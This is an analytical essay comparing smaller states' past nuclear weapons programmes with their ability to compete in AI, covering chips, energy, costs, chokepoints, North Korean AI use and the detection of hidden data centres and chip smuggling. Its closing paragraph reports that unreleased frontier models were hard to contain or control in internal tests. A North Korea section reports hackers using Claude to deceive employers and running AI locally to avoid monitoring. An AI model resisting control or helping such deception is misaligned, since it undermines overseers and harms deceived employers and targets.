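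Syria is the clearest case of force stopping a nuclear programme. In September 2007 Israel bombed an unfinished reactor at Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria, and then said nothing publicly, so that President Bashar al-Assad could avoid retaliating without losing face. Syria never rebuilt the reactor. The programme was young and depended on a single building, so one raid could destroy most of it.

Iran had several plants, thousands of centrifuges and decades of experience. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites for twelve days, destroying or badly damaging its known working enrichment plants. They attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. According to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026), a ceasefire followed on 8 April, and in June the two governments agreed to negotiate a final nuclear deal by 17 August, but they missed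 the deadline.

Nobody outside Iran knows how much of its enriched uranium it still has. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA's last estimate of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025, and that the agency cannot establish where the material is now. It contains about 265 kilograms of U-235, which is more than ten significant quantities, and well over nine tenths of the work needed to enrich it to 90 per cent is already done. Iran has also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan but has not let inspectors see it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

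By late 2026 the two sides were deadlocked. Iran refused to send its enriched uranium abroad (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*) and was making the inspectors' return depend on a wider agreement (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). In November President Trump was considering new strikes (Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges*, 2026). Iran has no known nuclear weapon, so the attacks may have worked. But they also left inspectors unable to monitor the uranium and gave Iran a stronger reason to want a bomb.

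The threat of force has had similarly mixed effects. A report by Norway's defence research institute, FFI (2014), notes that in 2003, the year the United States invaded Iraq, Libya cancelled its nuclear programme, Iran halted parts of its own and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The invasion can't have caused all of this, since North Korea announced its withdrawal two months earlier and Libya had been looking for a deal since the 1990s. In 2011 a NATO-led coalition backed the uprising that overthrew Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korean officials often cite his fall as a lesson in the danger of giving up a nuclear programme.

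### Pressure from a protector

Taiwan and South Korea had capable scientists, growing industries and dangerous neighbours. They also depended on the United States for their defence. South Korea began a weapons programme in the early 1970s and tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and dropped the French deal the next year, after the Americans made clear that the alliance was at stake.

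Taiwan took more persuading. The Diplomat's *North Korea Goes Nuclear* (2019) counts three attempts, in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, and says that each time Washington convinced Taiwan it would lose more in American support than it would gain from the bomb. The last attempt ended in 1988, after Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute who had been informing the CIA for years, defected to the United States with evidence of the work. The Americans then made Taiwan shut down its main research reactor.

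The United States was less willing to press other friendly governments. In 1969, President Richard Nixon accepted Israel's nuclear weapons as long as Israel kept quiet about them. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan over its uranium enrichment in 1979, but resumed it two years later because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. A protector can stop an ally's nuclear programme only if it cares more about stopping it than about the other things it wants from that ally.

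### What separates the successes from the failures

The table covers the twelve smaller states on Hymans's list plus Taiwan, which he leaves out because most specialists think it only explored the option. The middle columns describe each state before it had a weapon.

| State | Could it make fissile material? | Did an enemy attack its nuclear sites? | Did a protector make it stop? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
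| Israel | Yes | No | No | Weapons by about 1967 |
| India | Yes | No | No | Test in 1974 |
| South Africa | Yes | No | No | Device in 1979 |
| Pakistan | Yes | No | No | Tests in 1998 |
| North Korea | Yes | No | No | Test in 2006 |
| Brazil | On a small scale | No | No | Gave up around 1990 |
| Yugoslavia | No | No | No | Faded out in the 1980s |
| Libya | No | No | No | Gave up in 2003 |
| Iraq | Barely | Yes | No | Ended by war in 1991 |
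| Syria | No, reactor unfinished | Yes | No | Reactor destroyed in 2007 |
| Iran | Yes, up to 60 per cent | Yes | No | No known weapon by late 2026 |
| South Korea | No | No | Yes | Gave up in the 1970s |
| Taiwan | In small amounts | No | Yes | Last attempt ended in 1988 |

All five successful states could make their own fissile material, and nobody bombed their plants or forced them to stop before they had a weapon. None of the others met all three conditions. Brazil came closest, but its civilian leaders gave up the project after relations with Argentina improved, so a government must also keep wanting the bomb. There are only thirteen cases, and the conditions were chosen after the results were known, so they describe the past more than they establish a general rule. Wealth was a poor predictor of success, since Libya and Iraq failed despite their oil money, while Pakistan and North Korea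 succeeded despite being poor.

Management matters mostly because it determines how long the work takes. A slow programme gives enemies more time to find and attack it, and its own leader more time to make a disastrous mistake. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Iraq still needed about five more years when Saddam invaded Kuwait. North Korea was able to take 26 years to reach its first test because its artillery and China's support kept others from stopping it.

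## What would a smaller state need to compete in AI, and who has it?

A smaller state could take twenty years to build a bomb and still deter its enemies with it, but in AI it would have to catch up with companies that spend more every year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. At that rate, Anthropic spends about as much in two weeks as the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses estimated North Korea had spent on nuclear development in half a century.

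To compete seriously with the United States and China, a smaller state would have to train models at or near the frontier, which takes chips, electricity, researchers, data and money. Competing can also mean, more modestly, gaining economic and military strength from AI even if a state's advances are less dramatic than the superpowers'. *Artificial intelligence beyond the superpowers* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2018) argued that countries such as Australia, France, Singapore and South Korea could do this. The argument is still good, though it is mostly about using AI well.

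### Chips

AI chips do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). A data centre that draws one gigawatt holds roughly half a million current chips.

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries combined. The American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China's share is about 18 per cent by number of chips, but many of those chips are less powerful.

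Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They point out that both take elaborate industrial processes to make, and that compute largely determines what a model can do, much as the amount of fissile material affects the power of a bomb. Chips are also physical objects, so governments can track them more easily than ideas or data.

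Chips are certainly a bottleneck, as enriched uranium was. But a state with enough uranium for six bombs has a deterrent, and it keeps that deterrent when an enemy builds a thousand more. Compute is valuable in competition only relative to what others have, and the total is growing fast. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that it has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If a state bought 3 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2026 and then stopped buying, and the trend continued, its share two years later would be:

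$$\frac{3\%}{3.3^2} \approx 0.3\%$$

Another difference is that chips are for sale. Nobody sells weapon-grade uranium or rents out centrifuges to a state that wants a bomb, but Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, wants as many customers as it can get. Cloud companies also rent out chips by the hour, so a developer can train a model on hardware it doesn't own in another country.

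Making the chips would be harder. Pakistan and North Korea bought centrifuges and parts, then learned to build their own. But nearly all of the most advanced AI chips are made by one Taiwanese company, TSMC, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. China has tried hard to develop an alternative, yet Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. A smaller state starting from nothing would probably do worse.

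A government on good terms with Washington can get AI chips far more easily than any government could get weapon-grade uranium. A hostile government is worse off than the states that built nuclear weapons, because they could make their own fissile material and it cannot make its own chips.

### Who decides where the chips go

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) explains that since 2022 the United States has limited sales of top-end AI chips to China and several other states it considers a threat. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they apply to TSMC as well as Nvidia. After India's nuclear test in 1974, nuclear exporters needed a common agreement to restrict exports in a similar way. With AI chips, one government can impose most of the restrictions alone, although smugglers still get many chips into China.

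American policy affects friendly states too. In January 2025, President Biden's administration issued a rule that would have let 18 close allies buy AI chips freely but limited sales to most other countries, including Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). President Trump's administration withdrew it that May and began to approve large sales to the Gulf states case by case. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), the Commerce Department issued another interim rule in late 2026, and Congress was considering further restrictions. A smaller state that wants to build a large data centre has to allow for rules that can change within months.

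The United States may eventually be able to control chips after selling them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that manufacturers build in features that check a chip's location and lock it if someone tampers with it. Nobody can build such features into uranium, so inspectors have to keep returning to check it.

### Electricity

A one-gigawatt data centre running all year would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours of electricity. That is slightly more than either reactor at Koeberg can generate in a year, and over a third of North Korea's total, which is roughly 25 terawatt-hours according to South Korean statistics.

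Enriching uranium in centrifuges takes very little power by comparison. A modern plant uses about 50 kilowatt-hours for each separative work unit (SWU). Suppose that North Korea's older machines need twice as much. The known halls, with an estimated capacity of 90,900 SWU a year, would then draw on average:

$$\frac{90{,}900 \times 100\ \text{kWh}}{8{,}760\ \text{hours}} \approx 1{,}040\ \text{kW}$$

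This is about one megawatt, or a thousandth of what the data centre needs. The Y-Plant's process used far more power per unit of enrichment, but South Africa needed so little uranium that one small plant was enough.

A 2024 Epoch AI study found that energy made up only 2 to 6 per cent of the cost of developing a frontier model. The difficulty is delivering a gigawatt of electricity to one data centre, which can mean building power stations and transmission lines. France has an unusual advantage because its nuclear power stations produce a large surplus. Its net exports in 2024 came to about 89 terawatt-hours, enough to run ten one-gigawatt data centres for a year.

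### Researchers and data

Perhaps 1,000 people worked on South Africa's nuclear weapons over the life of the programme, and many of them had trained abroad and returned. AI also depends on a fairly small number of skilled people, and Epoch AI's 2024 study put research staff at 29 to 49 per cent of development costs.

China and the United States have the most top researchers, according to an Economist count cited by the bank MUFG (2026). The count goes by where people work, so a French researcher in California counts towards the US total. Several smaller states have excellent researchers but have struggled to build independent frontier companies around them. Geoffrey Hinton did much of his work on neural networks, the basis of modern AI, in Toronto before he joined Google in 2013. DeepMind started in London, and Google bought it in 2014. AI researchers in smaller states have far more places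 to go than South Africa's nuclear weapons builders had.

Data is the input most like uranium ore, which is plentiful but useless without a great deal of processing. Much of the text that companies use for training comes from the public internet, where a smaller state can collect it too. Our World in Data estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, trained on almost 13 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), over 2,000 times as much text as English Wikipedia. It also warns that developers might run out of high-quality human writing. One remedy is to generate new training data with existing models, but this takes compute, so a state short of chips may also be short of data.

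### One bomb programme, one training run, one data centre

Stumpf, who led South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, put the whole weapons programme at less than 680 million rand over ten years. Suppose that the government spent the full amount in equal parts through the 1980s. Converting each year's spending at that year's exchange rate, and adjusting for American inflation, gives about $1.5 billion in 2023 dollars. The usual figure of $200 million uses the weaker rand of 1995. South Africa's output in 1985 was about 125 billion rand, so as a share of one year's output the programme cost:

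$$\frac{680\ \text{million}}{125\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.5\%$$

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates of the most expensive AI training runs. The highest cost has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of 2023 dollars. The table uses $500 million as a round figure. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, or about $35 billion in 2023 dollars. By comparison, South Africa's economic output in 2025 was about $430 billion.

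| | Cost in 2023 dollars | Share of one year's South African output |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa's whole weapons programme | $1.5 billion | 0.5 per cent (of 1985) |
| One frontier training run | $0.5 billion | 0.1 per cent (of 2025) |
| One leading data centre | $35 billion | 9 per cent (of 2025) |

The training run looks cheap because the estimate includes the cost of the chips only for the months the run uses them, though someone has to own the chips. The estimate also leaves out the experiments a company needs to learn how to do the final run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final runs of the models it released. A state that wanted to develop its own methods would need something closer to the full $5 billion.

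South Africa's programme took about half of one per cent of a year's output. The same share today would be around $3 billion for Israel or the UAE, $10 billion for South Korea and a little over $20 billion for Britain or Japan. Any of these countries could pay for the training run with that money, but not the data centre. Britain and Japan would have to spend nearly 1 per cent of a year's output to afford the data centre. By comparison, the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American output, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. The UAE can also draw on state investment funds worth more than a trillion dollars.

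The richer smaller states can therefore afford a data centre, but only one. Epoch AI estimates that the AI industry's capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, enough to pay for about 26. A single one would cost more than North Korea's annual output, which South Korea's central bank puts at roughly $30 billion.

### Hosting compute and controlling it

A data centre on a country's soil may belong to a foreign company and serve foreign customers. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips. The American companies also build abroad, so part of the 18 per cent that went to smaller states belongs to them.

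Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record, for each country, which ones its companies supply and which ones take place on its territory. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, while four take place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of connection means the government controls an element.

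South Africa relied on the United States for fuel for its Safari-1 research reactor until the United States stopped supplying it. A government with a foreign-owned data centre in its country has a similar problem, because the owner decides what runs there and the United States decides whether new chips arrive. The government could seize the data centre, and the chips would keep working for some years, but it would struggle to replace them while others bought better ones.

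Hosting data centres still brings revenue, trains local engineers and gives the host something to bargain with. A state can also negotiate a guaranteed share of the computing time, though that share lasts only as long as the agreement.

### Eight smaller states

The United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models, according to an August 2026 chart by Poleg based on a selection of notable models. The eight states below are among the strongest of the rest. The chip numbers are examples rather than national totals, and several come from plans that companies or governments announced in 2025.

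| State | Models | Compute | Dependence on the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral's models | Mistral's planned centre with 18,000 Nvidia chips | Nvidia chips |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind does much of its work in London | Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer with 5,448 Nvidia chips | Google owns DeepMind; Nvidia chips |
| UAE | Falcon, K2 Think | A planned one-gigawatt centre for OpenAI and others | Export licences; American partners |
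| Saudi Arabia | ALLaM | American approval for up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips | Export licences; American partners |
| South Korea | LG's Exaone, Naver's HyperCLOVA X | A planned purchase of over 260,000 Nvidia chips | Nvidia chips |
| Japan | Preferred Networks' PLaMo, SoftBank's Sarashina | ABCI 3.0, a public supercomputer with 6,128 Nvidia chips | Nvidia chips |
| Israel | AI21 Labs' Jamba | A commercial centre with about 4,000 Nvidia chips | Nvidia chips; many engineers work for American firms |
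| Canada | Cohere's Command | A public plan from 2024 to spend C$2 billion on compute | Nvidia chips; an American company runs Cohere's new data centre |

All of these states have trained models, but they rely on Nvidia chips that none of them could replace if the United States cut off the supply.

France has the best claim to having an independent AI developer. Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, trained its Large 3 model on 3,000 Nvidia chips and released it in December 2025. ASML had become its largest shareholder a few months earlier, which meant that much of its new money was European. But 3,000 chips is well under one per cent of what a one-gigawatt data centre holds, and a planned centre with 18,000 chips would still hold less than a twentieth as many. France has enough electricity to run far more chips if someone pays for them.

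DeepMind's researchers in London help build some of the world's most capable models, but Google decides what they work on and trains the models on its own chips, mostly abroad. The British government also has a respected institute that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Britain therefore has knowledge and influence, but its government could not build a frontier model without persuading many people to leave Google.

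The UAE and Saudi Arabia have money, land and energy, and could soon host more compute than any European country. Their own models are less impressive. K2 Think, which a university in Abu Dhabi released in 2025, started from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The UAE's largest AI company, G42, had earlier agreed to remove Chinese equipment to win American trust and a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. The region is also exposed to war. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

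South Korea probably has the best combination of inputs, with several companies that train large models, a strong electronics industry and a government willing to pay. Even there, independence from foreign models is hard to achieve. In January 2026 the government dropped Naver from a competition to develop a national model because part of its entry used weights from Alibaba. Japan has similar strengths and more money, but its developers have mostly concentrated on smaller models and the Japanese language. Israel and Canada have first-rate researchers but much smaller markets, and their leading companies sell mainly to businesses rather than trying to match the largest American models.

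These states are unlikely to catch up soon at the current rate of building. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that in 2031 the United States will still own about 69 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent, Europe 5 per cent and all other countries 11 per cent. This is only a forecast, and a pooled European or Gulf project could change the shares. But Europe's 5 per cent would be spread over dozens of countries and many owners.

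### The power to withhold

Companies in some smaller states make things that the United States and China cannot do without. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that builds extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC uses these machines to make the chips in Taiwan. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung, along with the American company Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that this memory accounts for 63 per cent of the cost of AI chip components. Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and tools used to make chips.

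Pakistan's engineers eventually reproduced the centrifuges whose designs Khan had copied in the Netherlands. ASML's chipmaking machines contain more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries, so someone who stole the drawings would still lack nearly everything needed to build one. China has been trying to build such machines for years, with far more money and industry than Pakistan had.

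A chokepoint lets a state slow others down, but not build a frontier model itself. The Netherlands, for example, has ASML but no leading AI developer. Using a chokepoint is also risky, because the state that holds it depends on others too. ASML's machines contain important American parts, which is one reason the Dutch government agreed to keep the best ones out of China. Taiwan relies on the United States for arms, and a halt in chip exports would wreck its own economy. China also has a chokepoint, with about 90 per cent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*.

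Still, nobody can currently build frontier AI at scale without Taiwan and the Netherlands, whereas the nuclear powers could build bombs without South Africa or North Korea. An AI agreement between the United States and China would need Taiwanese and Dutch cooperation to control the supply of chips, even though neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands is close to having a frontier model.

### North Korea's chatbot and its hackers

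In November 2026 North Korean state television showed a chatbot called Fountain of Wisdom at a technology exhibition in Pyongyang. Kim Il Sung University and a local software company developed it, according to *North Korea unveils ‘Fountain of Wisdom’ AI chatbot with strict limits* (The News International, 2026). Analysts at 38 North, a website on North Korea, think it is the country's first and say it answers questions in Korean and English (Dunya News, *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition*, 2026). On-screen instructions tell users to ask only about science and technology. A translation in *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot* (Dupré, 2026) includes a warning against "uncultured questions".

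Outsiders know almost nothing about the model behind North Korea's chatbot. Kim Min-jung, a researcher at a South Korean security institute, points out in Radio Free Asia's *North Korea unveils AI chatbot, but puts ideological control before innovation* (2026) that the country need not have trained it from scratch. Engineers could have downloaded an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can use, and adapted it with Korean text on a few older chips, though Kim has no proof that they did. In June, researchers at North Korea's State Academy of Sciences described a smaller version of GPT-2, an OpenAI design from 2019, which they had trained on Korean text to help a computer read handwriting. That is real research, but even the original GPT-2 was trained on about 4 billion tokens, some 3,000 times fewer than GPT-4.

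North Korea has experienced programmers. 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) dates the country's "Eunbyul" program, which played the board game Go, to 1998. Kim Il Sung University was using ChatGPT in its AI teaching by early 2025, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea seen using ChatGPT in AI education* (2025).

Russia has offered North Korea some help. The two countries' treaty of June 2024 covers cooperation on AI (NK Insider, *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*), and in October 2026 their education chiefs agreed to more exchanges in the field (Sokolin 2026, *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI*). The Soviet Union's training agreement of 1956 eventually did a great deal for North Korea's nuclear programme. The scientists who came home could build a reactor from an old British design and local uranium,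 whereas AI researchers who come home from Moscow will still need advanced chips, which Russia cannot make and has trouble buying.

North Korea's hackers have used AI more visibly than its scientists have. Fortune (2025) describes how North Koreans used Claude to invent identities, pass coding tests and do the work once foreign companies had hired them. OpenAI banned suspected North Korean accounts for similar deception. In November 2026 Google reported that a suspected North Korean group had used AI coding assistants to spread malware in attacks on cryptocurrency organisations (Reddy, 2026, *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*). *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts also believe the country's hackers use AI to research and deceive targets.

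These cases show that North Koreans are quick to put foreign AI to profitable use. Banning their accounts helps only against models that a company runs on its own servers. TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI* reports that researchers found Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, running AI tools on its own machines to avoid being monitored. This takes capable programmers and modest hardware, but not the ability to train a large model. The chatbot is also weak evidence that North Korea has that ability, at least until someone outside the country can examine it.

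## Could a smaller state build advanced AI in secret?

South Africa hid the purpose of its enrichment plant, but not the plant itself. A state that wanted to develop powerful AI in secret could likewise build a data centre openly, call it a civilian project, and conceal what it trained there. Or it could try to hide the building, as Armscor hid its Circle weapons plant. On present evidence, a smaller state would find it very hard to hide a data centre large enough for frontier AI, but fairly easy to hide how good its models were.

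### What outsiders could observe

Outsiders knew much more about the existence and main sites of South Africa's nuclear programme than about its progress or the number of weapons. The same four questions apply to an AI project: whether it exists, where its main sites are, how far it has progressed, and how much computing power it has.

| Question | What outsiders could observe | How much it would tell them |
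|---|---|---|
| Does a project exist? | Chip purchases, hiring, informants | A lot about a large project, little about a small one |
| Where is it? | Buildings, power lines, cooling equipment | Enough to find most large data centres |
| How far has it got? | Released models, published research, informants | Very little about models the state keeps to itself |
| How much computing power does it have? | Sales records, cooling equipment, electricity use | A rough figure |

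Cooling equipment is the best physical clue to a hidden data centre. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which has to leave the building, as the reactor's heat did at Yongbyon. Epoch AI's researchers count the cooling units and fans in satellite images to estimate how much power a data centre uses. TechSpot reports that these estimates can vary by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn.

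Public records also help reveal hidden construction. A forum proposal, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, would combine building permits, grid-connection requests, job advertisements and water-use data. But most of the databases it lists are American, and a secretive government would not publish such records. Outsiders would then depend more on satellites, suppliers' sales records and informants. Network traffic is a weak clue from a distance, because most of the data in a training run moves between chips in the same building.

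### How large a hidden data centre could be

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how detection gets harder as a data centre gets smaller. It measures size in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of that size | Usually |
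| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Equipment that many ordinary buildings also have | Seldom |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive | No |

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study, in which a program searched satellite images for data centres. The program found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. But the table assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. If a state were trying, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

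A site with 10,000 H100s would have over three times as many chips as Mistral used to train its Large 3 model, but only about a fiftieth as many as a one-gigawatt data centre, whose chips would also be newer and faster. It could still break some of the rules that people have proposed for AI. Four of the agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten review would ban training runs above a fixed number of arithmetic operations, ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup>. An H100 can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If developers get 40 per cent of that in practice, 10,000 of them would reach a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> in:

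$$\frac{10^{25}}{10{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 2.5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 29\ \text{days}$$

Reaching 10<sup>27</sup> would take almost eight years. Satellites could therefore help to enforce the looser limits, but not the stricter ones.

Sales records give another estimate of how much could be hidden. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough and very generous upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, since a single owner would need to have all the missing chips. But knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is. Epoch AI's survey of large data centres located about 15 per cent of the chips.

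In Plan A, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagines an agreement in which the United States and China put their chips in data centres that both can inspect. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's AI compute. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the assumptions: China starts a year before the agreement, the United States enforces it competently, and diversion counts as hidden if it leaves no unambiguous evidence. The 80 per cent range is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent, and the median equals 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the start of the agreement. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) uses 1.5 per cent for the share of existing chips that inspectors would fail to find, close to the top of that range.

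A smaller state would have far less to divert. About a tenth of the world's AI compute has gone to China since 2022, so 0.5 per cent of the world total is roughly a twentieth of China's share. Suppose that a smaller state had 1 per cent of the world's compute and hid the same fraction of it. The world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the state could hide:

$$22{,}000{,}000 \times 1\% \times \frac{1}{20} = 11{,}000\ \text{H100-equivalents}$$

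That is about the size at which satellites begin to detect data centres. The world's stock of chips has grown since, which raises the figure. But a smaller state would probably hide a smaller fraction than China, which makes some of its own chips, and these are easier to divert than imports.

None of these estimates covers how long discovery would take. The history of chip smuggling provides some evidence on that, and on how many chips can go missing.

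### Where the smuggled chips went

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI combined two methods of estimating chip smuggling. The first adds up the cases in indictments and news investigations, discounts them for false or exaggerated allegations, and scales up the total to include undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the number of chips each one sells. The median estimates were 530,000 and 700,000. Their similarity is somewhat reassuring, although both methods may count some of the same chips. The greatest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central assumption is that outsiders have detected a quarter of it,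 but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent.

The reported cases come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nearly nine tenths of that:

- The Justice Department accuses employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment explicitly says that $510 million worth arrived.
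- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 or so were mostly a newer model, and Epoch AI counts them as about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Neither case has been proved in court. A plea deal covers a company called Hao Global, but that case involved fewer than 2,000 chips. There is therefore strong evidence that smuggling happens, but much weaker evidence of its scale.

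Nvidia long denied that its most advanced chips were being smuggled into China. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed they were (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and described a new Nvidia tool for detecting it. Senators also asked how many chips Megaspeed had received. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, calls Huang's answers evasive and writes that the number of diverted chips is still unknown.

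Megaspeed's history suggests that discovery can take years. It became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, when it had no customers and little money, and then bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the American government was investigating it. Nvidia stopped selling chips to Megaspeed in June 2025, but it reportedly kept getting them from other Nvidia customers. On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing a Chinese electronics executive of diverting servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). So investigators became suspicious within about a year, but two years later nobody had publicly established how many chips were missing or where they were.

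A smaller state that wanted 10,000 H100-equivalents would need less than 2 per cent of what Epoch AI thinks China obtained. One of the smaller cases on Epoch AI's list involved about that many chips. But China has dozens of established sellers, and Chinese law does not forbid selling smuggled chips. A smaller state would have to find its own suppliers, and a government that can buy chips legally has little reason to risk smuggling them.

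A developer can also use chips in another country. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing, the chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Renting chips avoids the need for a building that might attract suspicion, but it gives the cloud company a record of the customer. In November 2026 the United States banned China from renting large quantities of restricted chips. The same rule requires a licence to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which will give American officials better records of where the chips are supposed to go.

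Allison and Herzog observe that methods of detecting nuclear programmes have improved in bursts, usually after a failure. The discovery of the Khan network, for example, led governments to analyse trade data more closely. The new chip rule fits this pattern, as it came six days after the New York Times published an investigation of Megaspeed.

### What a known data centre does not reveal

The product and waste of an enrichment or reprocessing plant contain evidence of what the plant has done, and inspectors used this evidence in both South Africa and North Korea. Training an AI model leaves no comparable residue. The chips are unchanged, and the resulting files fit on a few storage drives.

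From outside, a data centre used to train a powerful model may look much like one used to answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as acknowledging that "even if we have a perfect analysis of a data center", outsiders may not know who uses it or how much they use it. Identifying the user would not show how capable the model was.

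Better software makes a secret AI programme harder to assess. The CIA overestimated the output of South Africa's Y-Plant because it did not know how badly the plant worked. An analyst who counts the chips in a data centre could instead underestimate what it can produce. If researchers find a more efficient way to train models, the same chips can produce a better model with no visible change to the building. Finding that method may take only a few people and some experiments.

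A nuclear test can also reveal a weapons programme to other countries. American and British aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive particles from the first Soviet test. An article from the Modern War Institute, part of the US Military Academy, argues that the first superintelligent AI is unlikely to give a comparable sign. A developer can test a model without anyone outside the building noticing. South Africa's gun-type weapon was a partial precedent because it needed no full-scale test either, but its designers still had to wait for the Y-Plant to produce uranium.

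Some AI progress in the United States has already happened out of public view. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. The companies' largest data centres are well known, but satellite images of them could not have revealed these models' capabilities. The public learned of them because the press reported employees' concerns.

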